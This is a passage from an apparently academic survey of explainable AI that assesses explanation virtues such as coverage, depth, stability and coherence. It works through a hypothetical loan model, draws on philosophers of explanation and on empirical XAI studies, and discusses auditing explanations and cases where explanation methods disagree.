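Narrow explanations are also hard to check from outside. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider a company that screens job applicants with a model and has an interest in making its explanations look fair. They examine whether the applicants, or a campaign group acting for them, could detect made-up explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations the applicants have received.

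Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat a local explanation as a region around a case together with a simple classifier meant to match the model inside that region. Anchors fit this description, and LIME explanations do too, with some interpretation. SHAP doesn't, because it isn't clear what region a SHAP score applies to. The *local loss* of an explanation is the share of cases in its region where the simple classifier and the model disagree. An auditor sets an acceptable local loss and tries to estimate how many of a company's explanations exceed it. She has only a random sample of cases, with the model's output and the company's explanation for each.

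The auditor can test an explanation only if other cases in her sample fall inside its region. An explanation's coverage, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call its *local mass*, is the proportion of all cases that fall inside that region. A's anchor is easy to test because it covers about 30% of applicants. But if a model has 20 independent features and an explanation's region includes half the people on each, its coverage is one half to the 20th power, or about one in a million. She would have to go through a million random cases, on average, to find one that tests it.

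Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor needs more data as the regions shrink, and that auditing is possible when the regions are reasonably large. They argue that in practice the regions are often far too small, and that with many features they can be exponentially small. Users and campaign groups who see only decisions and explanations then can't audit the explanations. Passing the audit wouldn't be enough for trust either, since explanations with a low local loss can mislead in other ways.

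Wide coverage makes a false explanation easier to catch, though it doesn't make an explanation more likely to be true. Zukerman counts coverage as purely pragmatic, so her classification leaves out this role.

The difficulty comes from the auditor's limited access. If she could submit invented applications, she could put as many as she liked in a single region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditing needs a third party with more access to the model, perhaps including its parameters or training data.

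### Explanations that apply to several models

All the coverage figures so far count cases given to a single model. Buijsman argues that an explanation is also better if it applies to more than one model. His example is an image classifier that recognises tench, a kind of fish, by looking for human fingers. Anglers like to be photographed holding a tench, so fingers were strongly correlated with the right answer in the training data, and relying on them was the easiest way to improve accuracy during training. The same explanation accounts for a hiring system that rejects women for engineering jobs and for Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier, which relied on snow.

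Covering many models with one explanation is different from using one tool on many models. LIME works on almost any classifier, but each explanation it produces is about only one. Buijsman's explanation covers all of these classifiers and suggests adding photographs of tench without fingers as a remedy.

However, such an explanation is a weak guide to any particular model. A model may not rely on a correlation in its training data, so someone still has to check, for instance by covering up the fingers. A more general explanation can also leave out useful detail. If a second bank approves loans at different thresholds, "they approve people with good incomes and low debts, and ignore the debts of the richest" is true of both banks' models, but A would still need her own bank's thresholds. Buijsman accepts that covering more models isn't always an improvement, because the models have to be relevant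 to the one in question, and he leaves open how to define relevance.

#### Written reasoning passed between models

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested a different kind of generality. They took the reasoning one language model wrote before answering a question, removed any statement of the answer, and gave it to other models in place of their own reasoning. If the reasoning captures something about the problem, and not just one model's quirks, the other models should reach the same answer.

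The experiment used five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On 100 medical calculations, shared reasoning raised agreement between models from 25% to 66%. On 100 examples of a task where models infer the instruction linking several inputs to their outputs, agreement rose from 54% to 62%. The 62% came from reasoning that several models composed together. At each step, two or more models proposed a next sentence, and another model selected the one that was least surprising given its own predictions.

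Models can agree on a wrong answer. On the medical calculations, the five models' average accuracy never exceeded 40%, whichever kind of reasoning they were given, so when they agreed 66% of the time, they must have agreed on a wrong answer in about a quarter of comparisons or more. Reasoning from a weak model could also lower accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% right with its own reasoning and 26% with OpenThinker-7B's.

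After a small DeepSeek model received further training with reinforcement learning on the medical task, agreement among the other models when they used its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy hardly changed, from 30% to 29%.

Pal and colleagues also asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate reasoning on the medical problems for how clear it was, how easy it was to follow and how confident they were that they had understood it. Kinds of reasoning that produced more agreement between models got higher ratings, and the ratings correlated more closely with agreement than with accuracy. Pal and colleagues urge caution because they compared only four kinds of reasoning. Participants also didn't have to use the reasoning they rated, because many lacked the medical knowledge to do the calculations.

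This kind of generality differs from Buijsman's because his explanation describes what several models already do, while shared reasoning changes what they do. If A's bank gave its model's written reasoning to four other models and they all approved her too, that would show that the reasoning leads other models to the same decision. The reasoning could still omit whatever led the first model to approve her.

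#### Circuits explained one at a time

Within a single network, coverage can mean explaining several behaviours with the same parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that research on circuits does this poorly. Researchers usually explain one task at a time and pay little attention to how circuits combine. An explanation gets no particular credit for using parts that also explain a related task. There are also no general laws about which circuits a network is likely to contain, and attempts to find the same circuits in different networks have had mixed results.

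Suppose the bank's network also sets credit limits, and one group of neurons that tracks debt feeds into both decisions. Two separate circuit explanations would each describe that group as if it served one purpose. A joint explanation would describe it once, and would also predict that interfering with those neurons changes credit limits as well as approvals. There is some evidence that real language models share parts across tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to induction heads, which are components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads operate in many different tasks.

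## Depth, or which what-if questions an explanation answers

*Depth* is the range of what-if questions about an output that an explanation answers correctly. An explanation can cover many cases without showing anyone how to get a different decision. "The model refuses everyone with an income below 50" covers 40 of the hundred loan applicants and is right about all of them, but they can't tell from it whether an income of 50 would be enough.

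The idea comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that explaining something means showing what it depends on. He tests for dependence by intervention, such as changing an applicant's debt without changing anything else that affects the decision. Buijsman quotes Woodward's definition. To explain why a variable Y has the value y, we need a generalisation G, which relates changes in some variable X to changes in Y, and a statement that X has the value x. Together, these explain Y if they meet three conditions.

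1. They are at least approximately true, and Y really does have the value y.
2. According to G, setting X to x gives y.
3. Setting X to some other value would give a different value of Y, and G correctly states which.

The full loan rule, together with A's income of 60 and debt of 10, meets all three. It implies that A is approved as she is and, correctly, that she would be refused if her debt rose to 25. One correct what-if answer is enough, even if G is wrong about other cases.

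The appeal to intervention rules out some calculations that look like explanations. Anyone can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height, because changing the shadow would not change the pole. Buijsman points out that the shadow does explain the output of an algorithm that calculates heights from shadows, because entering a different shadow length would change the height the algorithm returns.

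Buijsman adapts the definition to a model b. A generalisation G explains the model's output for an input X₁ if there is at least one other input X₂ such that

$$G(X_1) = b(X_1) \pm \varepsilon, \qquad G(X_2) = b(X_2) \pm \varepsilon, \qquad b(X_1) \neq b(X_2)$$

where ε is the largest error the explainer will accept. This works for a model that only approves or refuses, but it admits too much when the outputs are numbers. Suppose a model gives two applicants default risks of 0.30 and 0.32, and the margin is 0.05. A "generalisation" that gives everybody a risk of 0.31 passes, although according to it nothing an applicant does makes any difference. Requiring the two outputs to differ by more than 2ε would exclude it.

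### Measuring depth

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, argue that an explanation is deeper if its generalisation holds under more interventions. They distinguish this from how many objects the generalisation applies to. If one neural circuit occurs in both snails and humans, and another in a single species of snail, the laws of the first don't explain any one animal more deeply just because more animals share that circuit.

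A generalisation can hold up better than a rival in several ways. It may be more accurate over the same range of changes, hold over a wider range, or depend less on how a change comes about. For example, a formula that predicts a plant's height from the total water it receives will fail if a gardener pours all the water on it on the last day of the season. Hitchcock and Woodward think the most fundamental way is to turn a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law gives the time an object takes to fall from a given height, but only near the earth's surface. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so they also give the time on Mars.

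The table compares four explanations of A's approval by what they imply about changes to her application.

| Explanation | Debt of 19 | Debt of 25 | Income of 45 | Income of 95, debt of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a debt of 25, the model would have refused her | No answer | Right | No answer | No answer |
| At her income, the model approves debts below 20 and refuses the rest | Right | Right | No answer | No answer |
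| The model approves only people with incomes of at least 50 and debts below 20 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| The full rule | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The counterfactual in the top row is true, but if A expects her income to rise to 95, she can't learn from it that a debt of 25 would then be acceptable. Income is a background condition in the rule about debts at her income, as the planet is in Galileo's law, but it is a variable in the full rule.

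The rule with 90% fidelity, in the third row, has a wider range than the rule about debts but is wrong in part of that range. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, argue that philosophers have conflated two virtues, breadth and guidance. Buijsman draws on their work to distinguish breadth from accuracy. "This gene makes people take risks" is broader than "this gene makes people go bungee-jumping". If only low-density cholesterol causes heart disease, saying so is more accurate than saying that cholesterol in general does.

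The distinction between covering more objects and covering more interventions is less sharp for a machine learning model than it is for snails. The loan model gives the same output to anyone with the same income and debt, so asking what would happen if A earned 95 and owed 25 is the same as asking what the model does with a stranger who has those figures. The measures still differ, because coverage counts only actual applicants, while a what-if question can concern a combination of features that no applicant has. Unlike Buijsman, Hitchcock and Woodward also give an explanation no credit for applying to other models. His explanation of the tench classifier still gains depth in their sense, because it covers what would change with different training photographs.

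### Which XAI tools produce explanations

Buijsman argues that saliency maps don't meet the definition, because they show which pixels matter but not how the output would change if those pixels changed. They can still be useful. If a map shows that a tank detector relies on the sky, the developer knows something is wrong without a full explanation. Feature importance rankings fall short for the same reason, and LIME and SHAP also don't let users specify which alternative output they are asking about.

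Buijsman also rejects partial dependence plots, which show a model's average output at each value of one feature. This verdict needs more argument, since such a plot does relate changes in the feature to changes in the average output. For the loan model, it would show the approval rate falling from 60% to 20% at a debt of 20. But this is an average over all incomes, so A and B can't learn from it what would happen to their own applications.

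Buijsman thinks counterfactuals on their own fail too. Suppose someone throws a baseball through a window. He thinks "If the ball had been slower, the window would not have broken" sounds like an explanation only because listeners already know that glass breaks when hit above a certain speed. "If the Earth had been much heavier, the window would not have broken" is also true, since the ball would have hit the ground first, but it explains nothing to a listener who can't supply the physics. Likewise, A can infer from her counterfactual that the model has some debt limit, but she has to guess where the limit falls between 10 and 25 and whether it depends on her income. A person who only wants one way to get a different decision may not mind this.

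LORE, a method that explains single predictions with rules, comes closer. In Buijsman's example, LORE gives the rule that the model refuses a loan to a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car. In separate counterfactuals, the model would grant the loan if the income were above 900 or the applicant were an employer. Neither the rule nor the counterfactuals cover an income of 850. Buijsman concludes that LORE doesn't quite produce explanations, because no single rule covers both the actual case and a case with a different output.

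The gap is a stronger objection to LORE than its lack of a single rule. Hitchcock and Woodward require a generalisation to hold for every value in some neighbourhood of the actual one. Otherwise, an oscillating formula that happened to be right at a few scattered points would count as explanatory. LORE gives no answer in the gap, which is a lesser fault than giving a wrong one. If its rule had covered all incomes up to 900, the rule and the income counterfactual together would have given the outcome at every income, and it would hardly matter that LORE lists them separately. Buijsman himself allows several rules from a rule set to explain an output jointly.

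He counts surrogate trees as explanations almost automatically, because a tree's other branches show what would have happened to different inputs. But a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using a different feature, as in Rudin's race example, and then it wrongly predicts what happens when an input changes. If everyone with a debt of 20 or more happened to live in the north, a tree that split on region instead of debt would wrongly imply that A could lose her loan by moving house. A tree therefore has to be tested on altered inputs as well as on held-out applicants.

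Woodward's third condition seems too strict, because it also implies that an anchor is not an explanation, since an anchor covers only cases with the same output. The applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30, who paid off her debt after reading her SHAP scores, would have done better with the anchor "refuse if income is below 50", which implies that paying off the debt won't change the output.

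### Abstract variables and the pigeon

A table listing the model's output for every possible input would be the best generalisation by accuracy and range, but nobody could learn from it why a network labels a photograph "banana". Buijsman thinks this is partly because the table's variables are the colours of individual pixels. A good explanation would use a more abstract variable, such as whether the picture is mostly yellow. Variable A is more abstract than variable B if B's actual value implies A's value but not the reverse.

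The standard example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet card. "It pecked because the card was red" seems better than "it pecked because the card was scarlet". Woodward's reason is that we can also correctly infer from the first explanation that the pigeon would have pecked at a card of another shade of red.

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that this reasoning either fails to favour red or favours something that explains less than red. An explanation that cites scarlet has to specify an alternative to scarlet. If the alternative is cyan, each colour goes with exactly one outcome, just as red and non-red do, so Woodward's requirement that causes match their effects doesn't favour either explanation. To favour red, he would have to add that the variable should cover every way of getting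 the bird to peck. But this pigeon would also peck if someone gave it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum. The added requirement would therefore favour "red card or food or tickling or stimulation", which is more abstract than "red" and explains less. The same problem arises for most events, because most could have come about in several ways. In the loan case, the corresponding variable is "creditworthy", defined as satisfying the full rule.

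Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that moderately abstract explanations strike the right balance between specificity and generality. Buijsman adopts Blanchard's specificity condition, which removes whatever is irrelevant to the case at hand. While the card stays red, adding food changes neither its colour nor the pecking, so "red" is more specific than the long list. "Scarlet" is not more specific than "red" in this sense, because a card changed to another shade would no longer be scarlet. Buijsman puts specificity first and uses abstraction to choose between equally specific explanations.

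The condition gives a sensible result for applicant B, who has an income of 95 and a debt of 30. While his income stays at 95, no change in his debt affects the decision, so "income at least 90" is more specific than "creditworthy". However, it can reduce depth. If B's income fell to 60 and he paid his debt down to 10, someone who knew only about the threshold of 90 would expect a refusal, but the model would approve him.

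Buijsman's definition gives the wrong result for the banana. Suppose the picture has only three pixels, the first two yellow and the third blue, and the classifier answers "banana" if at least two are yellow. Buijsman prefers explanations like "the picture is mostly yellow" to ones like "the first two pixels are yellow". But turning the third pixel yellow changes neither the colour of the first two nor the output, so his definition counts the explanation that names the two pixels as more specific and favours it. The definition gives the right result for scarlet only because a plain card can't be two shades at once. If the card had scarlet and crimson stripes, his condition would favour "scarlet".

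Franklin-Hall concludes that Woodward's account needs a more substantive restriction on variables. One candidate is to count the what-if questions that a reader can answer in terms she already understands. By that count, "mostly yellow" is a better explanation than the two named pixels, because it lets her correctly predict the model's output for more altered pictures. An applicant can't use "creditworthy" to answer any what-if questions until someone tells her how it depends on income and debt.

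### Experiments with rules and single cases

If people need generalisations, those who receive them should predict a model's behaviour better than those who receive isolated cases. Buijsman cites experiments by Lim and colleagues, published in 2009 and 2013, on software that responds to its user's situation. Participants predicted the software's behaviour most accurately when they had decision rules stating why it gave its output, or why it didn't give a different one.

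The insulin experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) is less favourable to him. Some participants saw two counterfactual cases for each piece of advice, with the most relevant variable highlighted. They did no better than people without explanations at identifying the factor behind the advice or predicting what the system would advise. Others saw rules, which were also counterfactual, for example that the system would have advised a normal dose if the person had drunk one unit of alcohol or less. The experiment therefore compared a range of values with two single points, and even the range helped people only to identify the factor, not to predict the advice. Chromik and colleagues found that users generalise wrongly from SHAP scores, which shows that people look for a generalisation, but not that they would predict better if they had one.

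In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) directly compared ranges with points. Their 236 participants estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. Each received either no explanation, feature importance scores, a point counterfactual (one set of changed feature values) or an interval counterfactual (a range of values for each feature). In the first round, participants saw the AI's prediction and the explanation while they estimated the true price. Only the interval group was significantly more accurate than the group without explanations, though the point group narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079). In a later round, the interval group also chose more often to let the AI set the price, but this effect disappeared when three of the ten features were hidden.

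Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between one type of explanation and another, so their description of interval explanations as superior goes beyond their results. Participants could also have become more accurate by following the AI's prediction more closely. The second round was a better test of depth, because participants had to predict the AI's price for new houses without seeing an explanation. No group did significantly better than any other. Either ranges don't help people predict a model, or people don't apply what they learn from one house to the next.

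How much a person wants to know about alternatives also depends on what they are doing. In *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025), 17 people compared explanations of smart-home behaviour. They preferred counterfactuals for fixing a problem and plain causal explanations when time was short.

Psychologists also use "depth" for how far an explanation supports a user's efforts to make sense of a system. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) rate this on a seven-level scale, the Explanation Scorecard. Their deeper questions include how the system works and what it can get wrong. An explanation could answer many what-if questions and still rate poorly on this scale if its readers couldn't form a mental model of the system from it. Buijsman counts decision trees as explanations, while Hoffman and colleagues list them with saliency images as mere clues. When they applied the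 scale to recent research, they found that many systems still offered explanations from its lower levels.

### Whether these explanations are causal

Woodward developed his definition for causes, but it isn't obvious that an applicant's income causes a model's output. Zukerman sets aside the causal side of depth, which includes how far back an explanation traces a chain of causes. For A, this would mean explaining why the model's debt limit is 20, which may be because past borrowers with larger debts often failed to repay. Hitchcock and Woodward accept such history as a further dimension of depth. This history is useful to an engineer who wants to change the limit, though it may not be to A.

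Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, accept only explanations that trace a causal chain. A companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), distinguishes these explanations from descriptions of correlations or general laws. A surrogate tree would fail the requirement even if it correctly predicted the effect of every possible change to the input, because it leaves out the network's intermediate steps.

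Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, also looks for mechanisms, and regards neurons as mathematical abstractions of parts of the physical hardware. One of his examples is a 2021 study in which Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI examined the neurons that an image classifier uses to detect curves. They sorted the neurons in the classifier's first five convolutional layers into families and traced the connections between them. Simple filters fed into neurons that detected lines and early curves, and these fed into the curve detectors.

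Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, rejects the causal reading that he adopted in 2022. He argues that a model is a mathematical object, not the physical process on any particular computer. If a faulty chip made the bank's computer refuse A, the chip would have caused the refusal, but the refusal would not be the loan model's output. The model's output still depends counterfactually on its input, meaning that a different input would give a different output. Hitchcock and Woodward had already allowed for such non-causal explanations. For example, the stability of planetary orbits depends on how many dimensions space-time has, although it makes little sense to talk of intervening on that number.

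Without causes, the flagpole problem returns. Methods that search for counterfactuals start from a desired output and find the nearest input that produces it, so one could say that the input also depends on the output. Buijsman answers that any computer running the model must have the input before it can calculate the output, and that this order gives explanations their direction. He accepts that this answer doesn't work for every explanation of a model. One theorem, for example, shows that no classifier can satisfy three common definitions of fairness between groups at once, except in special cases. The theorem explains why a model that is fair by one definition is unfair by another, but it involves no sequence of steps.

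All sides would answer A's question about a debt of 25 by running the model, so it makes no difference to her question who is right. It matters more whether what-if questions may concern the model's parts as well as its inputs. Franklin-Hall observes that an explanation of how a mechanism works answers every question that a summary of its inputs and outputs does, and also covers what would happen if the mechanism broke down. An accurate account of a network's neurons would therefore be deeper than the full loan rule, because it would also predict the effect of disabling some of the neurons. A can't disable any neurons, so the extra depth gives her no reason to prefer that account.

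## Coherence within an explanation, between explanations and with prior beliefs

An explanation that answers many what-if questions usually has several parts, and the parts can contradict one another. Suppose the bank explains its loan model with two rules: "approve if income is at least 90" and "refuse if debt is at least 20". The income rule is right about all 20 applicants it covers, and the debt rule is right about 40 of its 50. But applicant B, with an income of 95 and a debt of 30, meets both conditions, so the rules give him different outputs.

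Coherence is the virtue of fitting together, whether among the parts of one explanation, among several explanations of the same model, or between an explanation and what its reader already believes.

### Contradictions and ad hoc exceptions

An explainer can check a rule set for contradictions without running the model.

1. Take two rules that give different outputs.
2. For each feature, find the values that both rules allow. A rule that doesn't mention a feature allows all its values.
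3. If every feature has at least one such value, some input meets both conditions, and the rules contradict each other on it.
4. Repeat for every other pair of rules with different outputs.

The two loan rules clash over anyone with an income of 90 or more and debts of 20 or more, because both rules apply to them. Testing the rules on a sample of applicants is a less reliable way to find this clash than comparing their conditions, because the sample may include nobody like B.

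The model gives only one output for each input, so if two rules give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them is false. A consistent explanation can still be false. For example, "Refuse everyone" never contradicts itself but is wrong about 40 applicants. A decision tree can't contradict itself either, because each input reaches only one endpoint.

The bank could also put its rules in order and apply the first one that fits. B then gets a single output, but the debt rule now means "refuse if debt is at least 20 and income is below 90", and someone who reads that rule alone won't know this. A simpler fix is to state the debt rule as a tendency. "The model refuses most people with debts of at least 20" is true and consistent with B's approval.

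Zukerman distinguishes consistency from *internal coherence*, which excludes ad hoc facts added only to fit a particular outcome. The rule "Refuse if debt is at least 20, unless the applicant is B" is consistent and correct for B, but wrong for the other nine people with high incomes and high debts. Changing the exception to "unless income is at least 90" makes the rule correct for all ten and for the next such applicant. Zukerman treats internal coherence, unlike consistency, as merely pragmatic. The example suggests that it is also epistemic, since an exception made for one person tends to fail on new cases.

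### Similar inputs and similar explanations

If two applicants are almost identical, one would expect the explanations of their decisions to be almost identical too. This property is called *stability*. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a standard measure of it in 2018, which *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) gives as

$$L(x) = \max_{x' \in N(x)} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

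Here φ(x) is the list of feature scores for input x, and N(x) is the set of other inputs within distance ε of x. L(x) is the largest change in the scores per unit of change in the input, so a low value means a stable explanation.

For applicant A, who has an income of 60 and a debt of 10, SHAP scores are perfectly stable if ε is 5, because everyone within that distance of her gets the same scores. For other inputs, the scores can change abruptly between similar applicants.

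| Income | Debt | Decision | Income score | Debt score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 19 | Approved | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 60 | 20 | Refused | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| 89 | 10 | Approved | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 90 | 10 | Approved | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Between debts of 19 and 20, the ratio is 0.76. The scores change because the decision does, and scores that stayed the same would hide this. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give a more careful version of the usual requirement, which faults a method only if it gives different explanations when both the inputs and the outputs are similar. They present this as an assumption behind many existing tests, without defending it. *There is More to Attention* (2025) describes a measure with the same aim, which gives worse scores to explanations that change while the model's behaviour doesn't.

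The people with incomes of 89 and 90 are a counterexample to the requirement. The model approves both, yet their scores differ by a ratio of 0.35. The scores should differ, because a debt of 20 would lead to refusal at an income of 89, while debt no longer matters at 90. An unstable explanation can therefore be faithful even when the outputs agree.

One remedy is to take changes inside the model into account. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes three relative measures, which compare the change in the explanation with the change in the input, the model's output or its internal representation. The third would suit a network whose internal activity shifts when income reaches 90, but it requires access to that activity.

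Stability measures can also mislead in simpler ways. Stating income and debt in single units instead of thousands divides L(x) by 1,000. A method that gave every applicant the same scores would be perfectly stable but useless. Many readers look only at the top few features, so *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) proposes an index for business decisions that weights each feature's change by the feature's rank.

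An explanation may be unstable because of the model or the method. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) bounds how much an explanation can change by multiplying the output's sensitivity to the input by the explanation's sensitivity to the output. If a tiny change to a photograph flips a network's answer, a faithful explanation may have to change sharply too. But methods also add instability. LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on one review can give the same words different scores. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Dombrowski and colleagues showed in 2019 that altering an input can change the attribution map arbitrarily while the output stays the same.

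*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that an explanation's stability depends on the combination of model and explanation method. It cites a 2021 medical imaging study by Arun and colleagues, in which the saliency method XRAI was the most repeatable on one network but performed differently on another. A bank that replaces its model would therefore have to test its explanations again.

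### Different methods on the same prediction

An explainer can also apply several methods to one prediction and see whether they agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction and 21 had run into disagreements. They cared whether the methods picked the same top features, ranked them in the same order and gave them the same signs. All but one said the raw scores of different methods were not comparable.

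Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. *Feature agreement*, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. *Rank agreement* counts only the shared features that also have the same rank in both. They then compared six attribution methods on several models.

- On a neural network trained on seven features of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for a number of defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but they measured it on the top five features, and any two sets of five out of seven share at least three. It could not have fallen below 60%.
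- On a classifier of news articles, rank agreement for the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1.
- On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP scored patches of the image, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolve disagreements between explanations. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either gave an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or said they did not know.

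More recent work attributes much of this disagreement to methods that measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) holds that disagreement is informative only if the methods share, among other things, a baseline and a way of altering the input. In B's approval, for example, plain gradients give both his income and his debt a score of zero, because a small change in either would make no difference. SHAP gives his debt −0.1, because it averages over applicants with other incomes. Both debt scores are correct for what they measure, so the disagreement is not evidence of an error in either calculation.

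*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to features that interact or depend on each other, and looks for regions of inputs where explanations agree. In the loan model, applicants could naturally be split at incomes of 50 and 90. The decision never changes within the band below 50 or the band from 90 up, so SHAP scores computed within either band are all zero. In the middle band, debt gets the whole score, 0.5 or −0.5. B's debt no longer appears to count against him. His income gets no score either, so the explanation has to state which band he is in and what the model does there.

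Disagreement can also arise when the method stays fixed and the model changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that SHAP scores differ between types of model even when the models make the same predictions. This need not be a fault in SHAP. If, again, everyone with a debt of 20 or more lived in the north, a model that used region could make the same prediction for every applicant as one that used debt. SHAP would correctly attribute the first model's predictions to region and the second's to debt.

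### Whether agreement is evidence of truth

Schuster and Boge propose two criteria for trusting explanations of opaque systems. *Explanation method robustness* concerns one method at a time. If z is an input together with its output, X(z) is the method's explanation of it, and d and d′ measure distances between explanations and between cases, then

$$d'(z_i,z_j) < \varepsilon \Rightarrow d(X(z_i),X(z_j)) < \delta, \qquad d'(z_i,z_j) > \varepsilon' \Rightarrow d(X(z_i),X(z_j)) > \delta'$$

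Similar cases get similar explanations, and different cases get different ones. *Explanatory robustness* requires that the results of several methods with the same goal, once converted into a comparable form, agree for the same prediction and not for predictions that differ. Schuster and Boge would test each method alone before comparing it with others, since the results of unreliable methods can agree by chance.

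The requirement that different cases get different explanations conflicts with coverage. "Refuse if income is below 50" is the right explanation for 40 applicants, however much their debts differ. Schuster and Boge anticipate such examples and offer a weaker version, in which different cases should only rarely get the same explanation.

The argument for comparing methods comes from the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies". If methods prone to different errors reach the same result, the result is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them. This argument requires the errors to be independent. Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, but SmoothGrad is an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input, so the agreement adds little evidence. Less closely related methods can share an error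 too. SHAP gives B's debt a score of −0.1 and LIME, with a wide enough neighbourhood, gives it −0.4. A reader who saw both scores would feel confident that B's debt had counted against him, but the model ignores debt at his income. Both methods make this error because they average over people who earn less than he does.

Disagreement between explanations also does not show that either is false. "Approved because income is at least 90" and "approved because income is at least 50 and debt is below 20" are both true of the ten applicants with incomes of 90 or more and debts below 20. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from underspecification, where the evidence fits several explanations and does not establish which is right.

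Agreement between methods is therefore good evidence only if the explainer can say why the methods would not all make the same mistake. Schuster and Boge offer no new data, and leave open how often explanations that meet their criteria are correct. Researchers could measure this using models built so that the correct explanation is known. Scoring each explanation for faithfulness does not easily settle which ones are correct, because those scores also conflict, according to *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*.

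### Explaining an output that people did not expect

B's approval is surprising to anyone who knows that the model approves only 10 of the 50 applicants with debts of 20 or more. To reduce this surprise, and so have the virtue of *conservativeness*, B's explanation must include the reason his debt didn't decide the case, which is that the model doesn't use debt when income is 90 or more. A list of his features without this rule doesn't remove the surprise. Someone who knows only B's debt would give him a 20% chance of approval, while someone who also knows his income and the rule would give him 100%.

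(Quine and Ullian's "conservatism" is a different virtue. It asks an explanation to conflict with as few earlier beliefs as possible, and B's explanation conflicts with the belief that high debt always counts against people.)

Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, generate such explanations for linear models by comparing two numbers for each feature. A feature's *effect* is its weight multiplied by its value in the case being explained. Its *importance* is its weight multiplied by its average value among training cases in the predicted class, which is roughly the effect one would expect. This comparison determines each feature's role in the explanation.

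| Expected effect on the prediction | Actual effect | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for | Strongly for | Normal evidence |
| Strongly for | Weak | Missing evidence |
| Weak | Strongly for | Exceptional evidence |
| Strongly against | Strongly against | Normal counter-evidence |
| Strongly against | Weak | Missing counter-evidence |

The program leaves out features that are weak in both effect and importance and fills in a sentence template for each of the rest. For a model that isn't linear, it needs a linear approximation such as LIME's, and the role of B's debt then depends on the neighbourhood in which the model is approximated. In the widest neighbourhood, debt has a strong negative effect, so the text would falsely describe it as counter-evidence that his income outweighed. With incomes from 85 to 105 and debts from 25 to 35, debt has a weight of zero, so its effect and importance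 are zero and the program leaves it out. That text would make no false claim about his debt, but it wouldn't explain why the debt didn't decide the case.

Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, derive the expectation from the training data.

1. For each of the person's feature values, find how often people with that value got each outcome. Of those with debts of 20 or more, the model approved 20%, against 40% of all applicants.
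2. If the value makes the predicted outcome less likely than usual, and less likely than not, treat a different outcome as the plausible expectation.
3. Record a conflict if the tree predicts the unexpected outcome. Record one also if a feature that seemed likely to matter isn't on the tree's path.
4. Pick the feature value with the strongest conflict. State the expectation, then explain why the tree decided otherwise.

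For B, the result would be something like "One might expect people with debts of 20 or more to be refused, but debt has no effect at incomes of 90 or more". However, the method treats every feature on the path as having had an effect. The tree extracted from the loan model tests debt before it tests whether income is at least 90, so debt is on B's path, and the text wouldn't include the statement that it had no effect. A tree that tested for incomes of 90 or more first would make exactly the same decisions and lead to the better explanation.

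In a study with 83 valid participants, people generally rated these explanations at least as highly as plain descriptions of the path, and valued them most when they had guessed a different outcome. The explanations were about twice as long, averaging 60 words against 29. Maruf and colleagues don't claim to have addressed what people actually expected. The procedure found a conflict in 78% of test cases on one dataset and every case on another, though it is unlikely that every output would surprise someone. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues later applied the idea to another kind of model in *Generating Simple, Conservative and Unifying Explanations for Logistic Regression Models* (2024).

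### Plausible explanations that misreport the model

An explanation can remove surprise without being true. The bank could tell a puzzled loan officer that the model counted B's twenty years as a customer in B's favor. She might well believe it, but the model never receives that information. Judging the explanation by its conservativeness would not help her notice the error, because the false explanation fits her beliefs better than the true one.

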